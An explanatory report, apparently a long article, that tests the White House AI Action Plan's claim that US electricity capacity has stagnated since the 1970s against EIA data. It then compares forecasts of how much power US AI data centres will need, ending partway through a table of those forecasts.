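# US electricity supply and the growth of AI: does a stagnant grid limit computing?

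## What does the claim say, and what do its figures measure?

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that draw power day and night. The largest new ones use as much electricity as a small city, and American engineers, executives and officials have argued for several years over whether the country can supply it. On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a 23-page programme for winning what it called a race with other countries. The plan states in its infrastructure chapter that "American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s" while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and that "America's path to AI dominance depends on changing this troubling trend."

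Three officials wrote the plan: Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in his second role as national security adviser. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, stressed that the plan contains proposals, and that these are limited to what the federal government can do with its own tools. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan, wrote in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional on the day the plan was released, that it listed steps for the next one to three years under existing law and funding.

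The full text is in AGORA (2025), an archive of AI policy documents, under the title *2025 AI Action Plan*. On permits, the White House wanted to exempt routine data-centre work from lengthy environmental review and to open federal land to data centres and the power plants that supply them. For the grid, it proposed to keep existing plants from closing early, push more electricity through existing lines, and find ways for large customers to manage their consumption at critical hours. It also wanted faster connections for "dispatchable" plants, which operators can turn up on demand, and power markets that reward reliability. The new technologies it named were enhanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion.

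The plan does not mention solar or wind. Plautz and Marshall (2025), in *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*, reported that wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80% of the capacity the country added in 2024. They also reported that President Trump signed an order on faster permits the day the plan was released, and promised in a speech that the United States would build as much new capacity as China that year. The plan's recommendations on the grid name no agency to carry them out, although many of its other recommendations begin with one.

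### The argument in five steps

The sentence about stagnation is one premise of a longer argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. US electricity supply has stagnated for decades.
2. China's supply has grown fast over the same period.
3. AI needs much more power than data centres used before.
4. The US grid cannot supply that power in time.
5. AI in the United States therefore grows more slowly than it otherwise would, and China gains.

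Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made much of this case in 2024, a year before the White House did. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his Situational Awareness, called power probably the biggest supply-side constraint and noted that US generation had grown barely 5% in a decade, though he thought abundant natural gas could solve the problem. *Build AI in America* (2025), by the AI developer Anthropic, estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and warned that the country was not on track to provide it. Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Kratsios that October about an "electron gap" with China and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that China had twice as much energy as the United States and was "growing straight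 up" while America stayed flat; the think tank CSIS published the event as *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). In January 2026 Elon Musk told an audience in Davos that "the limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power" and that the industry would soon make more chips than it could turn on (Fortune, 2026).

These people agree less than the list suggests. Huang immediately added that the United States was generations ahead on chips. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk said his warning did not apply to China. Aschenbrenner worried that data centres would move to autocracies in the Middle East, and he called the American barriers "entirely self-made". Anthropic wrote its paper to rebut the view that the United States could not build enough, and argued that the executive branch could remove the obstacles without new powers from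 Congress. The companies also have a commercial interest, since OpenAI and Anthropic buy electricity in bulk and Nvidia sells the chips that need it, which is a reason to check their figures but not to dismiss them.

Each step in the claim can also be true without the next. US demand grew by less than 1% a year over two decades, according to Anthropic, so output may have stayed flat only because nobody needed more. A grid with flat output may have plants that stand idle for much of the year, which data centres could use. A data centre can still wait for power in a country with plenty of power plants if the country lacks power lines or is slow to issue permits. Even a real shortage of power slows AI only if companies run out of power before they run out of chips or money, and China gains from it only if Chinese companies have chips to run.

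Much depends on the words "in time", because people can agree that supply stagnated and still disagree about how much a shortage delays computing. Some think power has become the binding constraint, which sets a company's pace whatever else it buys. Others think a shortage adds some months to a project and that developers with enough money find a way around it.

### Capacity, generation and the hardest hour

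"Energy capacity" has no fixed meaning in the power industry, and the White House gave no figures for it. In the previous sentence, the White House asked for "vastly greater energy generation", which is a different quantity.

Capacity, or nameplate capacity, is the most power a plant can produce at one moment. For large plants and whole countries the usual unit is the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts. Generation is the electricity that a plant produces over a period, and for countries the unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is what 1 GW delivers in 1,000 hours. The capacity factor links the two: it is a plant's actual generation divided by what the plant would produce if it ran at full power all the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so

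annual generation in TWh = capacity in GW × 8.76 × capacity factor.

A 1 GW plant that ran constantly at full output would generate 8.76 TWh a year. A 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25%, which allows for night, cloud and winter, would generate about 2.2 TWh. Data centres draw power much more steadily than solar farms generate it. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* compares them to factories and refineries, because owners of all three want their expensive equipment to run round the clock as close to full capacity as possible. A data centre that can draw 1 GW and averages 80% of that needs about 7 TWh a year. Generating that much would take a little over 3 GW of such solar farms, and the operator would still need batteries or another source after sunset.

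Musk did a conversion of this kind in Davos. He said that China was installing over 1,000 GW of solar a year, divided by "four or five", and arrived at about 250 GW of steady power, half of what the United States uses on average. The method is sound, but the starting figure is far too high. China added 429 GW of capacity of every kind in 2024, according to Lehane's letter.

The same calculation works for the whole country. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) gives total US capacity as 1,251 GW. At full power all year, those plants would generate nearly 11,000 TWh, while Aschenbrenner puts actual US generation at about 4,250 TWh, or roughly 39% of that maximum. The other 61% reflects times with too little sun or wind, maintenance, and plants that owners keep for the few hours of peak demand, so it should not be counted as spare.

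It is not always clear which of the two quantities a figure measures. Lehane compared 429 GW of new capacity in China with 51 GW in the United States. He then described the Chinese figure as more than half of "all global electricity growth" and the American one as 12%. These percentages cannot be shares of the world's new capacity, because if 51 GW were 12% of the total, the whole world would have added 425 GW, less than China alone. They may describe growth in generation or demand, or someone may have divided the American figure by the Chinese one, which also gives 12%. Huang also did not say which quantity he meant by "twice as much energy".

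Grid planners cannot tell from capacity or annual generation whether a grid will avoid blackouts. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and batteries can so far shift only a small part of a day's electricity from one hour to another. The grid therefore needs enough capacity to meet peak demand, the highest power draw of the year, which tends to come on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning. Planners also want some spare capacity, and the reserve margin is that extra as a percentage of expected peak demand. A grid with 115 GW of capacity and an expected peak of 100 GW has a reserve margin of 15%.

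However, much less than 115 GW may be available when supply is tightest. Gas plants break down or run short of fuel in a freeze, and solar farms produce nothing before dawn. Planners therefore use accredited capacity, the part of a plant's capacity that they count on at such times. To illustrate with hypothetical percentages, suppose a region closes 10 GW of coal plants credited at 80% and builds 10 GW of solar farms credited at 10% because its tightest hour falls on a winter morning. Its nameplate capacity stays the same, but its accredited capacity falls from 8 GW to 1 GW. A country's nameplate capacity can even grow while the margin between supply and demand shrinks. Data centres strain that margin more than most customers do because they draw nearly as much power in the tightest hour as in any other, unless their owners have agreed to cut back.

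### From the power plant to the chip

A transformer at the power plant raises the electricity's voltage, because high-voltage lines waste less energy over long distances. Transmission lines carry the power to a substation, where other transformers lower the voltage. A large data centre usually has its own substation. Inside the building, switchgear divides the supply among the halls, batteries cover short interruptions, and diesel generators are available for longer ones. Power supplies in the racks convert alternating current to direct current, and circuits beside each chip reduce the voltage to about one volt.

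A good share of a data centre's electricity never reaches a chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, draws 700 watts. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate of about 1,400 watts per chip including cooling, networking and storage, and at that rate 1 GW would run about 700,000 of them. Some published figures for data centres cover everything on the site, while others cover only the computing equipment. Anthropic notes that one widely cited forecast of AI's power demand covers only this equipment and so leaves out cooling. Two data centres described as "1 GW" may therefore draw quite different amounts of power from the grid.

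People who say that the grid cannot supply AI may mean that it has too few power plants or that it has too few wires and transformers. A data centre needs both generation and delivery. A finished one may have to wait for a transformer even though plants two states away have output to spare, and a new substation is of little use on an evening when the region has no generation left. The people who could fix one shortage often cannot fix the other.

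### Who decides what gets built

No single authority plans the American grid, which may be why the White House's grid proposals name no agency. Utilities own the local wires and serve the customers, and in many states they also own power plants. In other states, independent companies build plants at their own risk when they expect market prices to repay them, so a shortage there leads to new plants only if investors respond. State commissions set utilities' rates and approve their large investments. The commissions usually also approve the routes of transmission lines, even those that cross state borders, while local governments control zoning.

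In much of the country, a regional grid operator balances supply and demand, runs the wholesale market and plans new transmission, but owns no power plants. The largest, PJM, operates in 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, DC. ERCOT does this work for most of Texas. In the Southeast and much of the West, utilities do it themselves. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

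FERC, the federal regulator of interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, oversees the regional operators. The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales and the choice of power plants largely to the states, and ERCOT's market falls mostly outside FERC's reach because its grid stays within Texas. A big data centre is a retail customer and so falls under state regulation, but it can draw enough power to affect interstate transmission, which FERC regulates. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary started a federal rulemaking on how such "large loads", single customers that draw tens of megawatts or more, connect to transmission lines.

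FERC took a more cautious approach. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that on 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional operators under its jurisdiction to show that their rules dealt adequately with large loads or to propose better ones. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) cites energy analysts who said this approach shielded FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the extent of its authority.

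The jurisdictional boundary caused trouble again within months. PJM had planned to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation with them. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because such curtailment would intrude on the states' jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying new loads and new plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Texas, meanwhile, wrote its own rules, which its utility commission adopted in September after dropping a non-refundable connection fee and giving developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

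## Did US electricity supply stagnate after the 1970s?

Growth in US electricity output slowed in the 1970s, but output kept rising for three more decades and went flat only from about 2007. These figures come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, whose data on the country's power plants and their output begin in 1949. The White House dated the stagnation of American energy capacity to the 1970s, which does not fit the EIA data.

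| Year | Generation (TWh) | Growth per year | Capacity (GW) | Growth per year | Generation per person (MWh) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 334 | – | 69 | – | 2.2 | – |
| 1970 | 1,535 | 7.9% | 336 | 8.2% | 7.5 | 6.3% |
| 1980 | 2,290 | 4.1% | 579 | 5.6% | 10.1 | 3.0% |
| 1990 | 3,038 | 2.9% | 734 | 2.4% | 12.2 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 3,802 | 2.3% | 812 | 1.0% | 13.5 | 1.0% |
| 2007 | 4,157 | 1.3% | about 1,000 | about 3% | 13.8 | 0.3% |
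| 2020 | about 4,000 | −0.3% | 1,116 | about 1% | 12.1 | −1.0% |
| 2025 | 4,430 | about 2% | 1,279 | 2.8% | 13.0 | 1.4% |

Each growth rate is the yearly average since the row above. Generation figures up to 2007 come from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018), and the 2025 figure comes from Peterson's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026). The 2020 figure is an estimate based on that year's retail sales of 3,718 TWh, from EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026). Generation is about 8% higher than sales, mainly because power lines lose some electricity. The last two columns divide generation by population.

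The capacity column, from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026), shows net summer capacity, the most that plants can deliver on a hot day after running their own equipment. This is about 7% lower than nameplate capacity. (The 1,251 GW that OpenAI gave as total US capacity matches EIA's net summer figure for June 2025.) The 2007 entry is an interpolation between 978 GW in 2005 and 1,039 GW in 2010. Since about 2020, the total has also included a growing number of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

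On these figures, generation has nearly tripled since 1970 and nearly doubled since 1980, while capacity has almost quadrupled since 1970. Percentage growth rates exaggerate the slowdown because each decade started from a larger base. The country added 776 TWh in the 1960s, 755 in the 1970s, 748 in the 1980s and 764 in the 1990s. The 1980s figure falls to a little over 600 without factories' own plants, most of which EIA began to count only in 1989. Output therefore grew by roughly the same amount each decade for forty years. Growth slowed after 2000, and retail sales rose by only 3% in total from 2007 to 2023.

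Of the three measures, generation per person fits the White House's claim best. It rose quickly until 1990 and slowly until 2007, then fell. In 2025 it was only about 7% higher than in 1990, and 6% lower than in 2007. It is reasonable to argue that supply has stagnated relative to population since about 1990, but supply did not stagnate in the 1970s and 1980s on any of the three measures.

The mistake about dates is common, and even people who reject the rest of the argument make it. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), a newsletter article from a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that power will not hold the United States back much, but describes total US power supply as "flat as a board" over four decades. The EIA puts output in 1985 at 2,473 TWh, so it grew by 79% over the forty years to 2025.

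### The gas boom of 2001–2005

Just before output went flat, the US had one of the largest power plant construction booms in its history. According to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, American companies brought more than 220 GW of capacity into service from 2001 to 2005. Nearly all the net growth was in natural gas plants, whose capacity rose from 220 GW to 383 GW in EIA's series. Total capacity rose by 166 GW, less than CSIS's figure, presumably because owners closed old plants in the same years and because summer ratings are lower. EIA's *Electric Power Annual 2010 Data Tables* (2011) show that gas capacity grew by 60 GW in 2002 alone. For comparison, Lehane, in his letter for OpenAI, counted 51 GW of new capacity of all kinds in 2024.

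Developers built 60 GW of gas plants in one year under the main federal law on environmental review, which dates from 1970. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that America lost the ability to build power plants in the 1970s. However, the boom is weak evidence about other kinds of construction, because a gas plant beside an existing pipeline and transmission line needs few approvals compared with a nuclear reactor or a transmission line across three states.

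Developers also built more capacity than was needed. Capacity grew by about 3% a year from 2000 to 2007 while output grew by 1.3%, and the fleet's average capacity factor fell from 53% to below 48%. Utilities had also overbuilt in the 1970s, when they expanded capacity by 5.6% a year and output grew by 4.1%. They used up the surplus over the next two decades. In the 1990s, generation rose by 2.3% a year while capacity grew by only 1.0%. The clearest case is nuclear power, where EIA data show that generation rose by 29% from 1990 to 2000, although capacity fell slightly, because operators kept their reactors running for more of the year. A decade with little construction may therefore simply be the result of overbuilding in the previous one.

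### Capacity that planners can count on

The stagnation claim is stronger when it starts in 2010 and uses accredited capacity. CSIS reports that nameplate capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, but calls this growth deceptive. Over the same years, owners closed coal plants and developers built wind and solar farms, for which planners credit a much smaller share of nameplate capacity. CSIS concludes that accredited capacity has stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen.

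To make the adjustment, CSIS multiplied the national capacity of each type of plant by the percentage PJM gives that type, called its effective load carrying capability, and added up the results. PJM calculates these percentages by simulating many combinations of weather, demand and breakdowns to find how much perfectly reliable capacity a gigawatt of, say, solar could replace without making blackouts more likely.

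The table below repeats the exercise with EIA's net summer figures and the percentages CSIS quotes. It leaves out hydropower, which barely changed, along with oil plants and batteries.

| Source | Capacity, 2010 (GW) | Capacity, 2024 (GW) | PJM percentage | Accredited, 2010 (GW) | Accredited, 2024 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 317 | 174 | 84% | 267 | 146 |
| Natural gas | 405 | 506 | 78% | 316 | 395 |
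| Nuclear | 101 | 97 | 95% | 96 | 92 |
| Wind | 39 | 152 | 34% | 13 | 52 |
| Solar | 1 | 124 | 13% | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 864 | 1,053 | – | 692 | 701 |

So a 189 GW increase in capacity over fourteen years raised accredited capacity by 9 GW, or about 1%. By comparison, the gas plants that developers built from 2000 to 2005 added nearly 130 GW of accredited capacity, counted at the same 78%. The result supports CSIS, but the claim that wind and solar replaced coal is only partly right. Coal closures removed about 120 GW of accredited capacity, while new gas plants added 79 GW and new wind and solar farms together added about 54 GW.

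CSIS calls the adjustment rough because every grid operator has its own percentages. PJM's are low for solar because much of its risk falls on cold, dark winter mornings, whereas planners in California or Texas may worry more about hot August evenings. The percentages also depend on the mix of plants. As a region adds solar farms, each new one helps less, because the hour when supply is tightest moves to after sunset. Batteries make solar more useful by storing the afternoon's surplus for the evening. Applying one year's percentages to the 2010 fleet is therefore a simplification. So is omitting batteries, which grew from almost nothing in 2010 to 43 GW by the end of 2025.

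These problems probably do not overturn the conclusion. Even if the right national figure for solar were 40%, three times PJM's, accredited capacity would have grown by only 6% from 2010 to 2024, less than half a percent a year. More importantly, flat accredited capacity becomes a problem only when peak demand grows, and CSIS argues that two decades without growth left planners with little margin for new demand. CSIS also blames thin margins for supply failures in California in 2020, Texas in 2021 and the Southeast in 2022. Texas is a doubtful example, because the trouble there was mostly that plants and gas supplies froze, and more plants of the same kind would have frozen too.

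### Weak demand or obstructed supply

Electricity output can stop growing because customers don't want more or because companies can't build the plants and lines to supply it. If weak demand was the cause, the industry might expand faster once AI companies need more power, but if obstacles to building were the cause, AI companies will face the same obstacles.

The case for weak demand rests on how electricity use moved with the economy. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who has compiled these data for more than a decade, describes the pattern in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*. Before 1973, Americans' total energy use grew in step with gross domestic product (GDP), and their electricity use grew faster than GDP because the economy was electrifying. The oil shocks of the 1970s broke the link between energy and GDP, and total energy use stayed more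 or less flat while the economy grew. Electricity use then grew at almost exactly the same rate as GDP until the mid-1990s, when it began to grow more slowly than GDP.

Changes in demand could plausibly explain each break. By the 1970s most homes already had a refrigerator, so first-time purchases added less to demand. Expensive oil also made people more careful with all energy. Later, efficiency standards for appliances, better motors and LED lighting reduced electricity use, and some of the most electricity-intensive industries, such as aluminium smelting, shrank or moved abroad while services grew. Purchases by industrial customers were still nearly flat in recent years, at 977 TWh in 2016 and 1,009 TWh in 2023, according to EIA.

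According to EIA, US oil use fell from 40.2 quadrillion British thermal units in 2005 to 35.9 in 2025, and total energy use rose by only 2%. If obstacles to building power plants were the main reason electricity use stayed flat, one would expect oil use to have kept growing, because drivers didn't need a grid connection to buy petrol. The country wasn't short of fuel either, since its natural gas production more than doubled over the same period.

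Nuclear power, however, is the strongest evidence of obstruction. Reactor capacity grew from 7 GW in 1970 to 52 GW in 1980 and 100 GW in 1990, but was 97 GW in 2025. From the 1970s on, utilities cancelled around a hundred reactors they had ordered. Construction took longer and cost more than planned, and regulators tightened safety rules, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. High interest rates made delays more expensive. If the expansion of the 1970s and 1980s had continued, the country would have far more nuclear capacity, which planners credit at 95%.

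Transmission is the other strong example. Epoch AI favours the demand explanation but accepts that legal hurdles can impede construction, and mentions a transmission line that needed approval from 1,700 landowners. CSIS blames congested lines for much of the trouble wind developers have on the Great Plains, where the wind is best. Developers built just 5 GW of wind in 2024, the least in ten years.

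Weak demand and obstructed supply are hard to separate even for nuclear power, because a cancelled reactor can be evidence of both. Utilities ordered reactors expecting demand to keep growing by about 7% a year, and when growth fell to 4% and then to under 3%, they no longer needed many of them. But a reactor that goes over budget also raises customers' bills, which leads them to buy less electricity. In that case, obstructed supply causes weak demand.

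### What flat prices can show

Epoch AI uses prices to test whether weak demand explains the flat supply. If people had wanted more electricity than the industry could supply, the price should have risen. Epoch AI found that the average price, adjusted for inflation using the consumer price index, had barely changed in twenty years. It concludes that supply stayed flat because demand did, and that Americans may not have wanted much more power.

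This is good evidence against a large national shortage that grew worse through the 2010s. Such a shortage would have been hard to hide for that long, and someone would have had to pay for the expensive plants that keep a grid running when supply is short. But the test has weaknesses, and most of them make supply look better than it may have been.

Retail electricity prices can fail to reveal a shortage because of how they are set. State regulators approve most of them, as EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) notes, and generally base them on a utility's average costs. If a factory wants 200 megawatts where the substation is full, it waits or builds somewhere else rather than bidding up its neighbours' rates, so the shortage doesn't appear in the price index. A national average can also hide a shortage in one region if other regions have a surplus.

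Cheap gas also makes flat electricity prices hard to interpret. Shale drilling lowered the cost of the most important power plant fuel during the same two decades, which might have made electricity cheaper if there had been no obstacles elsewhere. Flat prices could mean that little changed, or that savings on fuel paid for lines and plants that had become harder to build. Epoch AI's chart doesn't show which, and because it covers only the past twenty years, it can't settle why growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s.

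Flat prices show that the industry could keep up with demand that hardly grew. The most important limit of this evidence is that it does not show whether the industry could keep up with future growth of 2% or 3% a year, because demand grew more slowly than that for most of the period.

Demand and prices have now begun to rise. Apricitas' *America's Electricity Gap*, a 2026 analysis in an economics newsletter, reports that residential prices had risen by more than 40% since 2020, and that electricity prices had risen more in four years than in the previous fourteen. After adjusting for general inflation, the increase is much smaller. But in EIA's figures, the average price across all customers rose from 12.58 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first five months of 2024 to 13.14 in the same months of 2025 and 14.07 in the same months of 2026. This 12% rise over two years was faster than general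 inflation. In August 2026 the average price was 14.87 cents, 5.1% more than in August 2025.

Apricitas takes the price increases as a sign of an electricity gap, because AI, heavy industry, heating and transport need more power and construction of plants and lines has not kept pace. By Epoch AI's own reasoning, rising real prices are evidence that supply is tight, but that evidence is weaker because other things also pushed prices up. Apricitas mentions the tariffs on wires, transformers and batteries, and the rise in fuel prices after the US attack on Iran. Prices also rose in 2021 and 2022, before AI used much power. How much data centres add to other customers' bills is a separate dispute.

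The evidence favours weak demand as the main reason output went flat after 2007. The surplus from the gas boom, the fall in oil use and two decades of steady real prices all support this explanation. Obstacles to building explain more about the kind of grid the country ended up with, which has slightly less reactor capacity than in 1990 and too few lines from the windiest places. Those obstacles did little harm while demand was flat, so few people had reason to remove them.

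### How fast supply and demand are growing now

US electricity use is growing again. Koomey, who adds rooftop solar to the official totals, finds no growth from 2018 to 2023, then growth of 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. He sees no "explosive" growth nationally and warns that two years do not make a trend. Apricitas describes the same upturn as a larger rise in two years than in the previous fifteen, but that comparison sounds dramatic mostly because growth was so low in those fifteen years.

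Generation by the plants that EIA counts grew even faster in 2025, by 2.8% according to Peterson. That added about 120 TWh, compared with an average of about 75 TWh a year from 1960 to 2000. The percentage increase was slightly above the pace of the 1990s. Sales to commercial customers, the category that includes data centres, rose by 2.9% and sales to industry by 0.7%. Growth varies widely by region. Generation on the main Texas grid is already nearly 30% above its pre-pandemic level, according to Apricitas, while EIA expects generation in PJM to grow by less than 15% from 2019 to 2027.

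According to EIA, new solar farms supplied roughly three-fifths of the additional electricity in 2025. Existing coal plants also ran more, and their owners are now closing them at the slowest pace since 2010. Total capacity rose by 41 GW in 2024 and 50 GW in 2025, and reached 1,297 GW in April 2026. Solar, wind and batteries made up almost all of the 2025 increase. Pat Knight of the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics counts over 70 GW of these three due to come online in 2026, up from 49 GW in 2025 (*Synapse Electricity Snapshot 2026*). However, the net additions of 2025, excluding batteries, were worth only about 7 GW at the tightest hour under PJM's accreditation percentages. Whether accredited capacity has started to grow again therefore depends heavily on how planners credit the 16 GW of batteries added in 2025.

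Renewables Now's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* reported that EIA at one point expected power-sector generation to rise by 1.1% in 2026 and 2.6% in 2027. Growth was well above that in the summer. In August 2026, total generation was 6.8% higher than a year earlier and retail sales were 4.6% higher, according to EIA. Much of this was air conditioning in a hot month, since households bought 7.9% more electricity. Commercial customers bought 5.1% more, and industry bought 1.5% less.

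## How much electricity will AI data centres need?

US data centres used 76 TWh of electricity in 2018, 1.9% of the national total, and more than 200 TWh in 2025, according to Crosier, Onghai and Sircar's *AI for AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives 176 TWh for 2023, an estimate from the Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab). Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, June 2026) puts consumption at 192 TWh in 2024, with calculated growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which gives about 234 TWh in 2025 and 300 TWh in 2026. The 2025 increase of about 42 TWh was roughly a third of that year's growth in US generation.

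The Berkeley Lab figures leave out cryptocurrency mining but cover every other kind of data centre, including those that handle email, video and company records. AI's share of the total is uncertain because most statistical systems don't measure it separately, as *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) points out. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, estimates in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) that AI accounts for 15–25% of data centres' electricity. That would have been 29–48 TWh in 2024, or about 1% of US consumption.

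AI's share of electricity use is rising quickly. Data centres use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that their consumption grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA put growth at AI-focused data centres at 50%. If consumption at other data centres did not fall, the AI-focused ones used at most 34% of data centre electricity in 2024, because 50% growth in a 34% share would by itself raise the total by 17%.

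Epoch AI's *AI energy use* measures capacity rather than consumption, and puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. At full power all year, 30 GW would use 263 TWh, more than half of the 485 TWh that the IEA gives for all data centres in 2025. That is too high to fit the IEA's growth rates, probably because AI chips spend much of their time below full power and companies bought many of them late in the year. Some chips may also have had no building to run in yet.

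### Counting chips

Epoch AI bases its 30 GW figure on chip sales. Its *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the main manufacturers have sold, using company earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and media reports. Epoch AI then multiplies the chips' power by 2.5 to cover the site's other power needs, such as networking, cooling and power losses. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that chips draw about 40% of an AI data centre's power.

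For one million chips that draw 1 kilowatt each, the calculation is:

1,000,000 × 1 kW = 1 GW for the chips

1 GW ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 GW for the whole site

2.5 GW × 8.76 × 0.8 = 17.5 TWh a year, if the site averages 80% of full power.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of 1,400 watts for each 700-watt chip implies a multiplier of two, which would reduce the result to 14 TWh. The 80% figure is much less certain than the multiplier, because few outsiders know how heavily companies use their chips.

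Smith and colleagues estimate this for each type of server with a simple formula:

average power = (power when working × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation)).

Utilisation here means the average intensity of computing over a year. They assume 80% for servers that train models. For servers that run finished models for users (inference), they assume utilisation reaches only 20% by 2030, because operators must buy enough servers for the busiest hours. They also assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If a working server draws its full rated power, which is a slight overestimate, a training server averages 84% of its rating and an inference server 36%. The same million chips would then need about 18 TWh a year for training but only 8 TWh for inference, provided that the rest of the site's consumption changed in proportion.

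Smith and colleagues had little measured data to check these assumptions against. Some industry experts told them that idle power might reach 50% of the rating, because operators keep servers ready to answer users quickly, but a hardware architect at a chip company confirmed the 20% figure. Raising both inference utilisation and idle power to 30% increased their estimate of total data-centre consumption in 2030 by 21%, the largest change in any single scenario.

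The chip counts are uncertain too. Market researchers often estimate them by dividing a manufacturer's estimated revenue by an average price, and they can see orders only six months to two years ahead. Smith and colleagues report that recent forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 were as much as 50% lower than earlier ones, even though revenue forecasts rose, because manufacturers were moving to fewer, more powerful chips. Their data also assign all of the world's custom AI chips to the United States, although Google, for one, runs some of its chips abroad. No one knows how long the chips will last, either, and an average life of four years instead of five would lower consumption in 2030 by 9%.

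Chip counting has another limitation that matters more for the argument about the grid. Smith and colleagues don't model changes in the availability of grid power, so their forecast assumes that buyers can plug in the chips market researchers expect them to receive. The forecast therefore estimates the demand the grid would have to meet, but provides little evidence of whether the grid will meet it.

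### Extrapolating past growth

A simpler method is to assume that today's AI capacity will keep growing at roughly its recent rate. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, estimated US AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025 and projected more than 50 GW by 2030. It reached broadly similar results from data on chip deliveries, capital spending and data centres.

Tenfold growth in five years is about 58% a year. The outcome depends heavily on that rate: in five years, 5 GW would become 27 GW at 40% a year and 160 GW if it doubled every year. EPRI acknowledges that extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Power demand that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, which no power system could supply.

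The starting point is also uncertain. If about half of Epoch AI's 30 GW was in the United States, American AI had about 15 GW at the end of 2025, three times the August estimate. A few months of growth can't explain a gap that large, so either one estimate is wrong or they count different things. Ostrovsky (2026) wrote in Epoch AI's July overview, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. That is twice the figure Epoch AI and EPRI had given eleven months earlier.

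### Adding up projects

Utilities have more direct information, because anyone who wants to connect a large data centre has to ask them for power. But a developer planning one campus can apply to several utilities and build wherever power is available first, and each utility may count the whole campus in its forecast. Other applicants have a site in mind but no tenant or financing. According to Crosier and colleagues, developers plan roughly 100 GW of data centres in Texas alone, which is more than the state's grid has ever supplied at once.

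Even a data centre that opens on schedule may draw much less power than its owner applied for. According to the IEA, owners fill the building with servers over several years and often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. *National Load Growth Report 2025*, by the power-sector consultancy Grid Strategies, found that utilities' forecasts implied about 90 GW of data-centre growth by 2030, while market analysts expected about 65 GW. Duplicate and speculative projects could account for much of that gap.

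*Powering Intelligence*, a 2026 EPRI study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, assumes that only some data centre projects will go ahead, depending on how far they have progressed. Its low scenario includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The medium scenario includes everything under construction, 75% of projects in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning. The high scenario raises the last two shares to 100% and 30%. Across the three scenarios, US data centres, including cryptocurrency mines, would use between 380 and 790 TWh in 2030. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) gives the corresponding peak loads as 45, 71 and 94 GW, up from 21–22 GW in 2024.

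The completion rates are judgements, because nobody has a record of past AI building booms from which to calculate them. A list of projects can also leave out future ones, since a developer that can build a large data centre in two years may not yet have announced everything it will open in 2029 or 2030. EPRI's 2026 projections are about 60% higher than its 2024 projections, mainly because companies announced and started so many projects in between.

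### Putting the forecasts in the same units

| Forecast | Published | What it covers | Main method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, cited by Anthropic | Early 2024 | US AI, computing equipment only | Industry analysis | 56 GW in 2028 |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | US AI | Outside forecasts and its own research | At least 50 GW of capacity in 2028 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | US AI | Trends | More than 50 GW of capacity in 2030 |
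| Blanford and colleagues | February 2026 | All US data centres and cryptocurrency mines | Project lists | 45, 71 or 94 GW of peak load in 2030 (380–790 TWh) |
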